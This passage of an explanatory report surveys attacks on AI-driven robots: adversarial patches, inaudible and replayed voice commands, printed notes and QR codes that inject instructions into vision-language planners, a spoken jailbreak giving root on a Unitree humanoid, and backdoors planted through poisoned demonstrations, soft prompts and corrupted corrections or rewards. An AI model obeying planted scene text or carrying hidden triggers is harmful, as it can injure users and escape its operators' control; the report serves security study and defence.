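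The physical test did not include an ordinary poster of the same size for comparison, so some of the fall in success rates may have come from putting a strange object in view. In a simulated test in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), an ordinary patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%, which suggests how large this effect might be. That rise of 16 percentage points is substantial, but success rates in Wang and colleagues' test fell by 60 and 50 points, so their pattern probably caused most of the damage.

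The attacker in this study cannot change the model or send commands to the robot, but does need some information from inside the model, including which parts of an image it gives most weight to. This information is easy to get if the model is public. A small company can save years of work by building an assistive arm on a public model, but attackers can then practise on their own copy of that model. Computing a patch took less than a minute on one data-centre processor. In simulation, blurring or compressing the camera images reduced the average failure rate only from 81.0% to about 80%.

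When an arm fumbles, its user can at least see that something is wrong. *Hidden in Plain Sight* also reports a demonstration in which a real arm, told to put bread in a basket, moved to a position the attacker had chosen and stayed there while the patch was in view. The arm resumed when the researchers removed the patch and froze again when they put it back. Anyone in the room could stop a feeding arm by holding up such a patch.

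A robot arm that competently does the wrong task may be more dangerous than one that visibly fails. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), researchers told a small arm to pick up a toy bee, which it did in all 15 trials without a patch. With a printed patch on the wall, it picked up a watch instead in 8 of 15 trials. With an earlier type of patch, it did so in 4 of 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the new patch works better than no patch is much stronger. If the objects were two bottles of tablets, the user might see nothing unusual in the arm's movement.

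### Commands that the user did not speak

The home arm's microphone has weaknesses similar to its camera's. An attacker can change a sound recording slightly so that people hear music or background noise while the speech recogniser detects a command. The same adversarial formula applies, with $x$ as a sound instead of an image.

An attacker can also give a device inaudible commands by shifting recorded speech to ultrasonic frequencies. A microphone's electronics slightly distort strong signals, and the distortion recreates the speech at ordinary frequencies inside the device, where the speech recogniser receives it. Ultrasound fades quickly in air and does not pass well through walls, so the attacker usually needs a loudspeaker nearby.

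A replay attack is simpler, because the attacker only plays back a command that the user once gave. If the home arm's user asks for her evening tablets, an attacker could replay a recording of that request an hour later, and the arm might bring her a second dose. Elsayed notes that many voice systems lack strong checks on who is speaking or whether a command makes sense in context. An attacker could make the recording with a phone or take it from a cloud account that stores voice data. Elsayed describes these attacks in general terms and gives no success rates for assistive robots.

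A system can defend against hostile spoken commands by checking the speaker's voice. It stores a numerical profile of the user's voice and accepts a command only if the similarity is above a threshold. A good recording of the user will score highly because it is her voice, and a synthetic copy may too. The system can also ask for a random phrase or look for signs that the sound came from a loudspeaker. These tests stop simple replays but make the system harder to use.

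Voice checks mainly burden people with impaired speech. A spinal injury can weaken the muscles used for breathing, so the home arm's user may speak more quietly when she is tired. Someone with dysarthria, which makes speech slurred or slow, may sound different from one day to the next. A strict threshold would reject many of their genuine commands, and they might struggle to say a random phrase. The problem is worse for people who speak through a communication device. Because their voice comes from a loudspeaker, a test for replays could lock them out completely, while anyone with the same device could produce the same voice.

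Varying the check with the risk would make more sense. The arm could obey "stop" from anyone but ask for a second confirmation, such as a press on a switch the user can operate, before it fetches medicine. A prankster could then interrupt her lunch, which is a real problem but a smaller one than leaving her unable to stop the arm.

### Signs and labels that the model treats as instructions

An attacker can carry out prompt injection without imitating the user, because a vision-language model converts both the user's request and the camera image into tokens (units of data) and processes them together. Developers can mark which tokens came from the user and train the model to give them priority. But this priority is a learned tendency, and the model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instruction from one written in the scene.

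Ignoring all written text would not solve this, because a useful robot sometimes has to act on what it reads. A wet-floor sign should change a robot's route, and a medicine label should affect which bottle it picks up. Burbano and colleagues give the example of road workers who direct self-driving cars with signs.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, tested how often printed notes change a robot's plan. They took overhead photos of a table with toy fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a note, and asked three vision-language models to choose an item and a basket. They tested each model with 20 hostile notes and one harmless one, using three table layouts, three versions of the user's command and ten repeats of each combination, for 5,670 trials in total. The models only produced plans, which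 were not carried out by a robot arm.

| Model | Mentioned the note | Complied when it mentioned the note | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

The last column is the product of the two middle columns because the model's written explanation mentioned the note in almost every successful attack (99.9%). These explanations gave the note as a reason to change the plan, so the models were not reacting to some hidden pattern in the picture.

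Notes that looked like ordinary labels never succeeded, but notes presented as messages from the system, an operator or a safety authority succeeded between 56.7% and 80.0% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. Surprisingly, attacks on those two models worked best when the user spelled out the sorting rule. Samarakoon and colleagues explain that an explicit rule gives the attacker something to rewrite.

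The number of trials makes the results look more precise than they are. There were only 63 different photographs, and the ten repeats used the same question at a setting that minimises randomness. The averages also depend on which 20 notes the researchers chose, and newer models may respond differently. Still, the harmless note never caused the attacker's outcome, which is good evidence that the wording of the hostile notes was responsible.

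Telling the models to ignore text in the scene cut the attack success rate to 0.3% for Gemini but only to 6.7% for GPT-4o. A second check of the finished plan also helped. Covering all text in the photographs before the models received them stopped every attack in 5,400 trials. Samarakoon and colleagues acknowledge that covering text could impair tasks such as reading medication labels. The home arm, for example, would be unable to read the labels when choosing between bottles.

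Burbano and colleagues tested whether printed signs could mislead models that generate commands for a small robotic vehicle. They placed another vehicle in its path, so the correct command was to stop, and put a sign on or beside the obstacle. They then photographed the scene with the robotic vehicle's camera under different conditions and recorded each model's command. GPT-4o wrongly generated a command to proceed about 4% of the time without a sign, 88% with a sign on the obstacle and 93% with a sign beside it. For InternVL, an open model, the rates were 17%, 54% and 42%.

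In one of these cases, GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned the risk of a collision but then treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to continue. So a model can identify a hazard and still give the wrong command. In a separate simulation where the drone actually flew, a sign diverted it to a roof covered in debris in 92% of runs. Without the sign, it always chose the clear roof.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) bypassed the camera and added hostile text directly to the list of things a robot had supposedly observed. The paper describes its success rates as an upper bound, since a real camera and text reader would sometimes misread a sign. However, an attacker who can put up a sign can usually choose the size of the letters, and large, clear lettering would prevent many of those errors.

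### Spoken and visual injection on Unitree robots

Prompt injection can also let attackers take over a robot, as they can through Bluetooth. Unitree's G1 humanoid uses an OpenAI language model to turn voice commands into actions, according to heise's *39C3*, a news report on a talk at the Chaos Computer Club's congress. The speakers' summary, CCC's *Skynet Starter Kit*, states that a single spoken or typed sentence got past the model's restrictions and let them run commands as root. This worked because the model's output could reach the operating system. If the model could only have chosen from a short list of movements, the attack would have given them much less access.

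At the Black Hat USA conference in August 2026, the security team BT6 demonstrated prompt injection on Unitree's Go2 robot dog. The Russian news article *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the team used the robot with two versions of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER model and attacked it only through its standard camera and microphone. They did not steal a password or change the firmware.

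In one experiment, BT6 spoke near the robot and compared its behaviour before, during and after the speech. The robot could treat what it heard as part of its task and become more aggressive. In another, the team showed its camera a QR code containing an instruction to find a person and run up to them, and the robot's behaviour changed noticeably. The team also found a built-in skill in the firmware whose name refers to attacking people, and a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. Both make an injection more dangerous because the attacker can use functions the robot already has.

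According to the article's headline, the robot attacked a person, but the text reports no injury. Antipov gives no trial counts or success rates, so his second-hand account is evidence that the attack can work, but not of how often it does. It is weaker evidence than the 50-trial patch experiment, although it involves a robot that people can buy.

BT6 sorted the failures into three kinds. The robot may move against its task or safety requirements, the attacker's input may replace the operator as the source of commands, or the robot may ignore, delay or reinterpret later commands because of what it saw or heard earlier. The last kind would be especially serious for the home arm's user, even if the false instruction lasted for only one meal. If her spoken "stop" goes through the same model as the hostile instruction, the model may disregard it. A stop switch that bypasses the model would still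 work if she can reach it with her head or chin.

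## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers in robot models

An attacker who can alter a robot's training data can train its model to misbehave in response to a chosen word, object or arm position. Unlike patches, signs and false commands, such a backdoor changes the model itself. Researchers have planted backdoors in several robot models, on real arms as well as in simulation, sometimes with fewer than ten false demonstrations. All the backdoors described below are the researchers' own, and none of these studies records an attack on a user.

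### Fitting movements to demonstrations

Imitation learning means training a policy to copy demonstrations. Each training example contains an image $I$, an instruction $T$ and the action $a$ that the demonstrator took. The policy $f_\theta$ looks at the same image and instruction and proposes its own action. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TrapVLA*, use a standard loss for the gap between the two actions. In simpler notation, it is

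$$L_{\text{honest}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{honest}}\,\lVert a - f_\theta(I,T)\rVert$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{honest}}$ means the average over the honest demonstrations. The double bars add up the absolute differences between the two actions. Suppose a demonstration moves the home arm's fork 20 millimetres forward and 10 up, and the policy proposes 16 forward and 11 up. The loss for that example is 4 + 1 = 5. Training changes $\theta$ in many small steps to reduce the average loss.

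The formula doesn't measure whether the recorded movement was sensible. If the fork goes to the user's cheek in a demonstration, a policy that copies the movement perfectly has a loss of zero.

### The second term and why ordinary tests pass

To train a backdoor, an attacker adds a second set of examples, the poisoned ones. In each of them, the image $I^*$ or the instruction $T^*$ contains the trigger, and $a^*$ is the harmful action. Liu and colleagues give the usual form of the combined loss:

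$$L_{\text{backdoor}} = L_{\text{honest}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{poisoned}}\,\lVert a^* - f_\theta(I^*,T^*)\rVert$$

The first term is the same as before. The second is small when the policy performs the harmful action in the presence of the trigger, and the weight $\lambda$ controls how much this term counts. An attacker who runs the training can choose $\lambda$, but one who only adds examples to somebody else's dataset can't, because the training software usually averages over all the examples. The ratio of poisoned to clean examples then acts as the weight. With 5 poisoned demonstrations and 495 clean ones of similar length, $\lambda$ is in effect 5/495, or about 0.01.

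A model can often make both terms small because the trigger separates the two kinds of input. The model can learn to bring food to the user's mouth when the trigger is absent and to do something else when the trigger is present.

A manufacturer's ordinary tests measure only how a robot behaves without the trigger. Staff give normal instructions, put normal objects on the table and count successes, and a well-made backdoor barely changes that count. Running ten times as many of these tests wouldn't help unless one happened to include the trigger, and testers can't try every phrase, object and arm position.

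Someone who used the trigger by accident might also mistake the result for a mechanical fault. Liu and colleagues trained a model to fail in four ordinary-looking ways: closing the gripper too early, gripping to one side of the object, letting go too early, and letting go in the wrong place. Each failure was triggered by a bland opening phrase, such as "Based on the task description". On a real arm running the π0.5 model, each phrase caused its intended failure in at least 93% of 30 trials per task. Without a trigger, the arm succeeded in 93.3% of trials with a toy eggplant and 100% with a cup. If the home arm let go of a cup slightly early, a carer would probably blame the gripper, and a technician who tested it without the phrase would find nothing wrong.

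### Five demonstrations in 500

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the strongest result for a small amount of poison. They used OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of the OpenVLA model, and LIBERO, a standard collection of simulated table-top tasks. They replaced 5 of the 500 demonstrations (1%) for one group of tasks with poisoned ones, in which the robot ignored its instruction, picked up a cup that served as the trigger, and put it on a plate.

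The trained policy completed its instructed tasks in 95.2% of 500 tests when the cup was out of view. With the cup in view and the instructions unchanged, it completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of tests. Making a robot complete the attacker's task is harder than making it fail, because the policy has to approach, grip, lift, carry and release the right object. Two earlier attacks that poisoned the same share of the training data succeeded in only 7.6% and 14.8% of tests. Under those attacks, the robots nearly always moved towards the cup but often lost control of the task later, which may be no safer for a person sitting at the table than a completed attack.

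Huang and colleagues made five poisoned demonstrations more effective in two ways. They first calculated a texture, size and position for the cup that would draw the model's attention. Then they trained separate sets of parameters on the 495 clean examples and the five poisoned ones, so that the clean examples would not outweigh the poisoned ones, and merged the results into one ordinary model file. When the cup's design was not calculated, the attack succeeded only 20.4% of the time, even with the full training method. With the calculated cup but a single shared set of parameters, it still succeeded 68.8% of the time.

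The second step requires control of the training process, so the 86.4% result does not mean that a stranger could hijack a robot this reliably by uploading 1% of a public dataset. The 68.8% result is more troubling because it suggests that much of the attack's strength comes from the trigger's design. An attacker could design the trigger using a copy of a public model, but would have to guess how the victim would later train that model.

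The attack also worked on a real arm, though less reliably. Huang and colleagues trained π0.5 on four tasks, each with 200 clean demonstrations and 2 poisoned ones (0.99%). When a blue cup was in the scene, the arm put it on the plate in 46 of 80 trials and failed its instructed task in 72 of 80. Without the cup, it completed 48 of 80 instructed tasks, compared with 50 of 80 for an unpoisoned policy. The 46 cup placements are better evidence of the attack than the 72 failures, because the unpoisoned policy also failed 30 times, but an arm is unlikely to put a cup its instructions didn't mention on a plate 46 times by accident.

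### One word in a community dataset

In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) tested a simpler attack that does not require control of training. They used SmolVLA, the small open model trained on community recordings, with an inexpensive SO-101 arm that had to put a Lego brick on a black square. They added zero, one (0.31% of the total) or three (0.93%) poisoned recordings to 320 honest ones. They made the poisoned recordings by editing honest ones, so an attacker would not need a robot. Each edit added an invented trigger word to the instruction and replaced the movements with a single fixed pose.

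| Poisoned recordings added | Success with a normal instruction | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | About 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | About 50% | 0% |

Each figure in the last column comes from 90 trials. With three poisoned recordings, the arm went to the fixed pose and stayed there. The trigger word had always come first in the poisoned instructions, but it also worked in the middle or at the end of an instruction.

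In the first row, an invented word cut even the unpoisoned model's success rate almost in half, from 50% to 27.8%. The effect of poisoning one recording in 321 is therefore better measured as a fall from 27.8% to 6.7% than as a fall from 50%, but it is still large.

Bühler and Schutera then applied the 1% figure to the community collection behind SmolVLA. They estimate that an attacker would have to contribute about 230 recordings to this collection of about 22,900. They did not poison the collection or train a model on a poisoned copy of it. For Open X-Embodiment, which has over a million recordings, 1% would be more than 10,000, which would be hard to hide.

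This arithmetic assumes that the share of poisoned data matters, but the number of poisoned examples may matter more. Bühler and Schutera cite research in which 250 poisoned samples were enough for language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If robot models behave the same way, a few recordings might be enough in a collection of any size, whereas if the share matters, large collections offer some protection. The experiment used one model, one task and one dataset size, so it cannot show whether the share or the number matters more.

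### Words, objects and starting positions

A trigger has to be absent from ordinary tests but available when the attacker wants it.

An attacker can send a trigger word to the robot remotely, for example through a hijacked phone app or smart speaker. A rare word is unlikely to come up by accident, but an attacker who chooses a common phrase could wait for the user to set off the backdoor.

An attacker who uses a visible object as a trigger needs no access to the robot's software after training. The object only has to be in view, and it may already be in the room. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, used common workshop objects as triggers for two commercial arms, the FANUC LR Mate 200iD and the xArm 6. They poisoned five recordings, 10% of the training set. Across two tasks on each arm, the trigger caused the planned mistake,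 such as dropping a screw while lifting it, in 8 to 10 of 10 trials. Without the trigger, the arms completed the task in 8 to 10 of 10 trials.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the wrong movements within the arms' limits on speed, force and joint position, so a safety function that checks only those limits would not stop them.

Light, distance and viewing angle can make an object less reliable as a trigger. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore used the starting position of the arm's joints as the trigger, which the policy receives as numbers instead of pixels. They searched for a shift in position small enough that a person would probably not notice it, but that a model could learn to recognise. They ran the search on a substitute model, so an attacker needs the training data but no knowledge of the victim's model.

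The tests covered five models on five tasks with a real SO-101 arm. Each task had 100 recordings, 10% of them poisoned. From the normal starting position, the poisoned policies succeeded in 78.6% to 97.1% of trials, depending on the model and task. From the trigger position, they failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of trials. Heavily compressing the camera images had little effect on the attack, as expected, because the trigger is not in the image.

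The main comparison does not include the failure rate of an unpoisoned policy started from the same unusual position. The position itself may therefore have caused some of the failures, just as an unfamiliar word caused some of the failures in the SmolVLA study.

The attacker also needs a way to put the arm in that position. Guo and colleagues imagine a maintenance technician who sets the joints during calibration. This is plausible in a factory, but a technician with that much access could also damage the robot directly. The home arm might be easier to reach in one respect, because a carer or cleaner could push it into a different position while moving the wheelchair. Returning the arm to a fixed position before each task would undo the push, unless the attacker could also change that setting.

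Guo and colleagues argue that starting positions are more reliable triggers than objects. In their tests, two earlier attacks with visible objects caused failures in 35.8% to 76.2% of triggered trials. Objects appear more reliable in other studies. In *TrustVLA* (2026), a purple block cut a poisoned π0.5 policy's success to 1 of 30 trials on each of two real tasks. In simulation, a backdoor in another model remained highly effective when the trigger's appearance, size or location changed. Starting positions are probably useful to attackers more because they leave nothing for the user to see than because they work better.

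### A planner that turned towards a hand

Some robots use a language model to turn a request into a list of steps, which other software then carries out. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to put a backdoor into this kind of planner. The attacker never changes the main language model, which stays on a central server. The developer adapts the model to a particular robot with a soft prompt, a small set of learned numbers added to each request. The attacker either trains this soft prompt or supplies poisoned data for training it.

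The team tested seven open language models on household tasks, using 5,000 training examples. For each of two trigger words, they poisoned copies of 10% of the clean examples. When either word appeared in a request, the planner was supposed to tell the robot to find a knife, grab it and cut a hand. The attack scored between 97.3% and 100%. This score includes partial credit, so a plan that only found and grabbed the knife would count as two thirds of a success.

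Without a trigger, the poisoned planners scored between 99.4% and 100% for avoiding harmful steps, but their plans often failed. In a household simulator, their average success rate ranged from 44.5% to 70.7%, depending on the model. The unpoisoned planners were also unreliable, with slightly lower rates of 37.4% to 68.8%, so the attack did no visible damage to performance.

Al Nahian and colleagues also used several triggers in one model, so that an attacker could switch words if somebody became suspicious. When they chose ten triggers by hand, unrelated words set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time, which might reveal the backdoor during ordinary use. Choosing triggers with their optimisation method reduced this to 2.5%.

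In a demonstration on a real robot, an arm on a wheeled base was asked to serve an apple, with a trigger word at the end of the request. Its plan was to put the toy apple on a cutting board, pick up a toy knife and cut a toy hand on the table. DeGeurin (2026), in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, makes clear that the hand was a model, although the headline could suggest a real one. The demonstration shows that a real arm can carry out the harmful plan, but no trial count is reported, so it is unclear how reliably the arm would do so. The same team has also designed a defence that could catch such plans before the robot acts on them.

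### What the attacker has to control

| Study | Model and task | Poisoned data | Result without trigger | Result with trigger | Real-robot evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, simulated table-top tasks | 5 of 500 (1%) | 95.2% success | 86.4% completed the attacker's task | π0.5 completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials |
| Bühler and Schutera | SmolVLA, placing a Lego brick | 3 added to 320 (0.93%) | About 50% success | 100% failed | All trials on a real arm |
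| Guo and colleagues | Five models, five handling tasks | 10% | 78.6% to 97.1% success | 89.5% to 98.3% failed | All these trials on a real arm |
| Al Nahian and colleagues | Seven language models, household plans | 10% for each trigger | 99.4% to 100% score for avoiding harmful steps | 97.3% to 100% score for producing them | Demonstration with a toy hand, no trial count |

The figures for the triggers measure different things. In the SmolVLA study, dropping a brick counts as a completely successful attack, but Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the robot completes the delivery of the wrong object.

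The attackers also need very different kinds of access. Huang and colleagues' full method and TrapVLA require control of training, which a dishonest employee or a contractor hired to adapt a model might have. The SmolVLA attack requires only that someone accept a few recordings into a dataset and that the trigger word later reach the robot. State Backdoor requires access to the data and, at the moment of attack, to the arm. MuTRAP can work through either the data or a tampered soft prompt.

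A company that built the home arm might download a public model, add community recordings and pay a contractor to adapt the result. It would be trusting the people involved at all three stages. The contractor could do the most damage, but the company would know who they were. An anonymous contributor to a dataset has less control over the finished model but is much harder to trace.

### Whether retraining removes a backdoor

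Developers usually fine-tune a downloaded model, continuing its training on their own demonstrations. If those demonstrations are clean, the second term of the loss disappears. But this does not directly remove the backdoor, because clean examples do not contain the trigger and so never correct the model's response to it. The backdoor fades only if fine-tuning happens to change the parameters that encode it.

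Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, found that fine-tuning changed a model's vision and language parts 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts closest to its movements. Their attack, INFUSE, plants a backdoor in the stable parts of a public model. They then fine-tuned the model on clean data, as a customer would. In simulation with OpenVLA, the attack scored 95.3% after fine-tuning, compared with 31.7% for an earlier backdoor called BadVLA. When they planted their backdoor in the parts that change most, it scored only 10.8%.

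On a real arm, INFUSE scored 79.8% after fine-tuning, measured as the fall in success relative to a clean model. Averaged over three tasks, the poisoned policy succeeded in 28.3% of trials without the trigger and about 5% with it. Even the clean policy succeeded in only 29.3%. The backdoor probably survived fine-tuning, but the test provides little evidence of how the attack would affect an arm reliable enough to sell.

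In two other studies, the attack also persisted after fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned model on clean data, and its success rate on the attacker's task fell from 86.4% to 77.4% after 1,000 training steps and 73.4% after 5,000. Its success rate on normal tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so part of the decline may be because the model got worse overall. Zhang and colleagues still saw the planned mistake in three or four of five trials after fine-tuning, although five trials are too few for a reliable rate.

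Fine-tuning on clean data therefore does not reliably remove backdoors. It considerably weakened the older backdoors and may weaken others, but a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't know whether it is a kind that fine-tuning weakens. These experiments cover only one round of fine-tuning, so they do not show what would remain after the years of updates a home robot might receive.

### New rooms and public datasets

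Researchers ran most of these tests in the setting where they had collected the training data, or in a close copy of it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test unseen environments or new arrangements of objects. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) argues that current VLA models already cope badly with ordinary changes in their surroundings, such as different lighting. A model that responds to a trigger in a laboratory might therefore fail to recognise it in the home arm's kitchen.

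Poor performance in new rooms could also make a backdoor look stronger than it is. If researchers count every failed task as a successful attack, failures caused by the kitchen's lighting will raise the attack's measured success rate. A useful test would run a poisoned and an unpoisoned policy in the same unfamiliar room, each with and without the trigger. Huang and colleagues' hijacking measure is less prone to this error because bad lighting is unlikely to make a robot deliver the attacker's chosen object.

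None of these studies estimates how often public robot datasets contain poisoned data. The researchers poisoned their own data, so their results show that an attack is possible, but not whether anyone has carried one out or whether the public datasets are clean.

A search for poison might also find backdoors planted for a legitimate reason. Guo and colleagues suggest that dataset owners could use State Backdoor as a watermark, because a company whose robot misbehaves from the secret starting position probably trained it on their data. In their tests, this method identified the correct position on the first attempt 97.3% of the time on average. Whatever the owner's motive, the home arm would still misbehave for its user whenever it started from that position.

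## Attacks on what a robot learns after delivery

An attacker could teach the home arm bad behaviour in the flat even if the manufacturer delivered it with clean training data and no backdoor. The attacker could do this through the corrections the arm receives, the ratings of its attempts, its stored memories or the policies that other robots helped to train.

There is less evidence here than for poisoned demonstrations, which Huang and colleagues, among others, tested on real robot arms. Searches of research preprints, including those from 2025 and 2026, found no experiment that attacked a physical robot through its corrections, rewards, long-term memory or fleet updates, though news reports or conference talks may describe one. Researchers have built physical robots that learn in several of these ways, and have separately attacked similar kinds of learning in mathematical models, small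 simulations, image classifiers and text agents.

| Channel | Who can write to it | What changes | How long it lasts | Users affected | Evidence from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | The user, carers, anyone who gets into the app or imitates the user's voice | A setting such as speed, or the policy itself | Until later corrections outweigh it or someone resets it | Usually one | Mathematical models, image classifiers |
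| Rewards and preferences | Whoever rates the robot's attempts, or can falsify a sensor that the score depends on | Which actions the policy favours | Until training on honest ratings reverses it | One, or everyone whose robot learns from the same ratings | Mathematical models, small simulations, preference datasets |
| Long-term memory | The user, and anyone whose message, document or web page the system reads | Stored facts, preferences and procedures | Until someone deletes the entry and its copies | One household, or more if users share a memory | Text agents |
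| Fleet updates | Anyone who controls a contributing robot, its ratings or the training server | The shared policy | Until the maker retrains it or restores an old version | Potentially the whole fleet | No robot test found |

### How ten corrections change a feeding speed

Suppose the home arm stores its approach speed as a single number $v$ and updates it after every correction:

$$v_{\text{new}} = 0.95\,v + 0.05\,u$$

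Here $u$ is the speed requested in a correction, so each correction moves the stored speed one twentieth of the way towards $u$. The arm starts at 0.20 metres per second (m/s), and the user's therapist considers anything above 0.25 m/s too fast. These numbers are invented, and a real arm might follow a more complicated rule.

An attacker gets into the phone app and keeps asking for 0.60 m/s. The first correction raises the speed to 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.22 m/s. The second raises it to 0.239 and the third to 0.257, which is already too fast. After $n$ hostile corrections, the speed is

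$$v_n = 0.60 - 0.40 \times 0.95^n$$

After ten corrections, the speed is about 0.36 m/s, 80% faster than at the start. No single correction adds more than 0.02 m/s, so a check only for sudden jumps would accept them all.

The damage takes longer to undo than to cause. If every correction after the attack is for 0.20 m/s, the arm needs 23 of them to get back below 0.25 m/s. At two corrections a meal and three meals a day, that would take about four days.

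A more patient attacker could hide hostile corrections among honest ones. If one correction in ten is for 0.60 m/s and the rest are for 0.20 m/s, the average request, and therefore the long-run average speed, is 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.24 m/s, just inside the therapist's limit. The speed jumps after each hostile correction and then drifts down again. If the hostile corrections are evenly spaced, it peaks just below 0.25 m/s, but two in a row at that point would raise it to about 0.27 m/s. A fixed maximum outside the learning rule would stop this, although an attacker could still hold the speed at the maximum. EU machinery law also addresses limits on learned settings.

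### Mistaken teachers and hostile teachers

Researchers have long studied how robots can learn from people who teach badly. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes learning from noisy and imperfect demonstrations as a core challenge. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, 2021) treats each correction as imperfect evidence of what the teacher wants, and its method can learn even when the feedback is only weakly correlated with that aim.

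Random mistakes tend to cancel out. If the home arm's user has a tremor and selects 0.10 m/s as often as 0.30 m/s when she means 0.20 m/s, the long-run average stays at 0.20 m/s. An attacker's corrections all push in the same direction, and the attacker can watch the result and choose when to send the next one. These corrections may correlate perfectly with the attacker's aim rather than the user's.

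*A Teacher-Student Markov Decision Process-based Framework for Online Correctional Learning* (2021) describes a teacher who changes a limited number of a student's observations to help it learn faster. An attacker can use the same framework for data poisoning by choosing the changes that do the most harm.

A mistaken teacher can still do as much damage as a hostile one. If a rushed carer asks for 0.60 m/s ten times because lunch is late, the arm reaches the same 0.36 m/s. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) notes that some learning methods assume the teacher can always correct bad behaviour, which may not be true of non-experts. Its method lets the teacher choose which uncorrected parts of an attempt the robot learns from and which it discards. That would help a sincere carer, but an attacker could use the same control to discard the good parts. A manufacturer would want records of who sent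 each correction, to tell whether to give a carer better instructions or remove an attacker's access.

### The theory of attacking a learner as it learns

Theorists describe a poisoning attack by the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, and how much effort or risk of being noticed each change involves.

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, study a model that keeps learning from a stream of examples. The attacker replaces the correct answer $y$ with a mixture of that answer and the attacker's preferred answer $y^*$:

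$$y^{\dagger} = (1-a)\,y + a\,y^{*}$$

With $a=0$ the example is honest, and with $a=1$ it teaches exactly what the attacker wants. The attacker tries to bring the model close to the preferred answers while keeping $a$ small. A number $C$ sets the price of large changes. For a simple linear model that learns from large batches of examples, the best attack eventually moves the model this fraction of the way from honest behaviour to the attacker's target:

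$$d = \frac{1}{1 + C/\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of examples that the attacker can alter. With $C=1$, the model ends up halfway to the target if the attacker can alter every example, and about 9% of the way if the attacker can alter only one in ten. This is similar to the speed example, where one hostile correction in ten moved the average 10% of the way from 0.20 to 0.60 m/s.

Small batches help the attacker, who can tailor each change when examples arrive one at a time instead of making one change that suits a whole batch. With $C=1$ and every example open to change, a model that learns from single examples moves on average 75% of the way to the target, compared with 50% for very large batches. According to this theory, a robot arm that updates after every correction is therefore learning in the way that is easiest to attack.

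The theory also predicts that if a model chooses between two answers and the attacker wants the wrong one, its accuracy will collapse suddenly once the attack pushes it past the halfway point. Margiotta and colleagues saw similar collapses in image classifiers that distinguished between handwritten digits or between cats and dogs. Under attack, a robot's feeding speed would rise gradually, but a yes-or-no decision, such as whether the user has finished chewing, could change abruptly.

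The attacker in these experiments knows the model's current state, which is a strong assumption. But in the simpler models, an attacker who planned only one update ahead did almost as well as one who knew all the future data. None of the models had a defence against poisoning.

### Rewards that make the wrong action look best

An attacker who can change a robot's reward scores can choose what it learns without ever demonstrating a movement. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, write the attack on rewards, in simpler notation, as

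$$\min_{\hat R}\;\lVert \hat R - R\rVert \quad\text{such that}\quad G(\pi^{\dagger},\hat R)\;\ge\; G(\pi,\hat R)+\varepsilon \;\text{ for every other policy } \pi$$

$R$ is the true reward for each action in each situation, and $\hat R$ is the false one. $G$ is the average reward a policy earns, and $\pi^{\dagger}$ is the policy the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the smallest change to the rewards that makes this policy better than every alternative by a margin $\varepsilon$.

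An attacker can steer a robot that is still learning by lowering the rewards for every action except the ones the attacker wants. Suppose the home arm earns 1.0 for a gentle approach and 0.6 for a fast one. An attacker who wants fast approaches changes the reward to 0.5 whenever the arm is gentle. The arm then tries gentle approaches less and less often, so the attacker has fewer rewards to falsify. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the average change the attacker makes to the rewards per step shrinks over time if the learner is reasonably efficient. A security team that checked only the last week's rewards might therefore find nearly all of them genuine.

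This attacker knows the true rewards and how the environment responds to each action, but not which learning algorithm the victim uses. The main test was a simulation with four positions and two possible moves, which is far simpler than a kitchen where a robot might work.

A later attack requires much less knowledge. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the attacker targets a series of learners without knowing their algorithms or their environment. The attacker first gives rewards at random, which leads the early learners to try every action in every situation. By watching them, the attacker learns enough to mislead the rest. With suitable settings, this takes not much more effort than the best attack with full knowledge.

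The paper gives virtual assistants that adapt to their users as an example of such a series. An attacker could experiment on the first customers' devices to prepare attacks on later ones. The attacker would still have to observe the learners' actions and change their rewards, which requires much more access than putting up a poster.

### False preferences between two attempts

Many people find it easier to compare two attempts than to score one. The home arm might show its user two ways of bringing the fork to her mouth and ask which she prefers. Training software often turns such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model:

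$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

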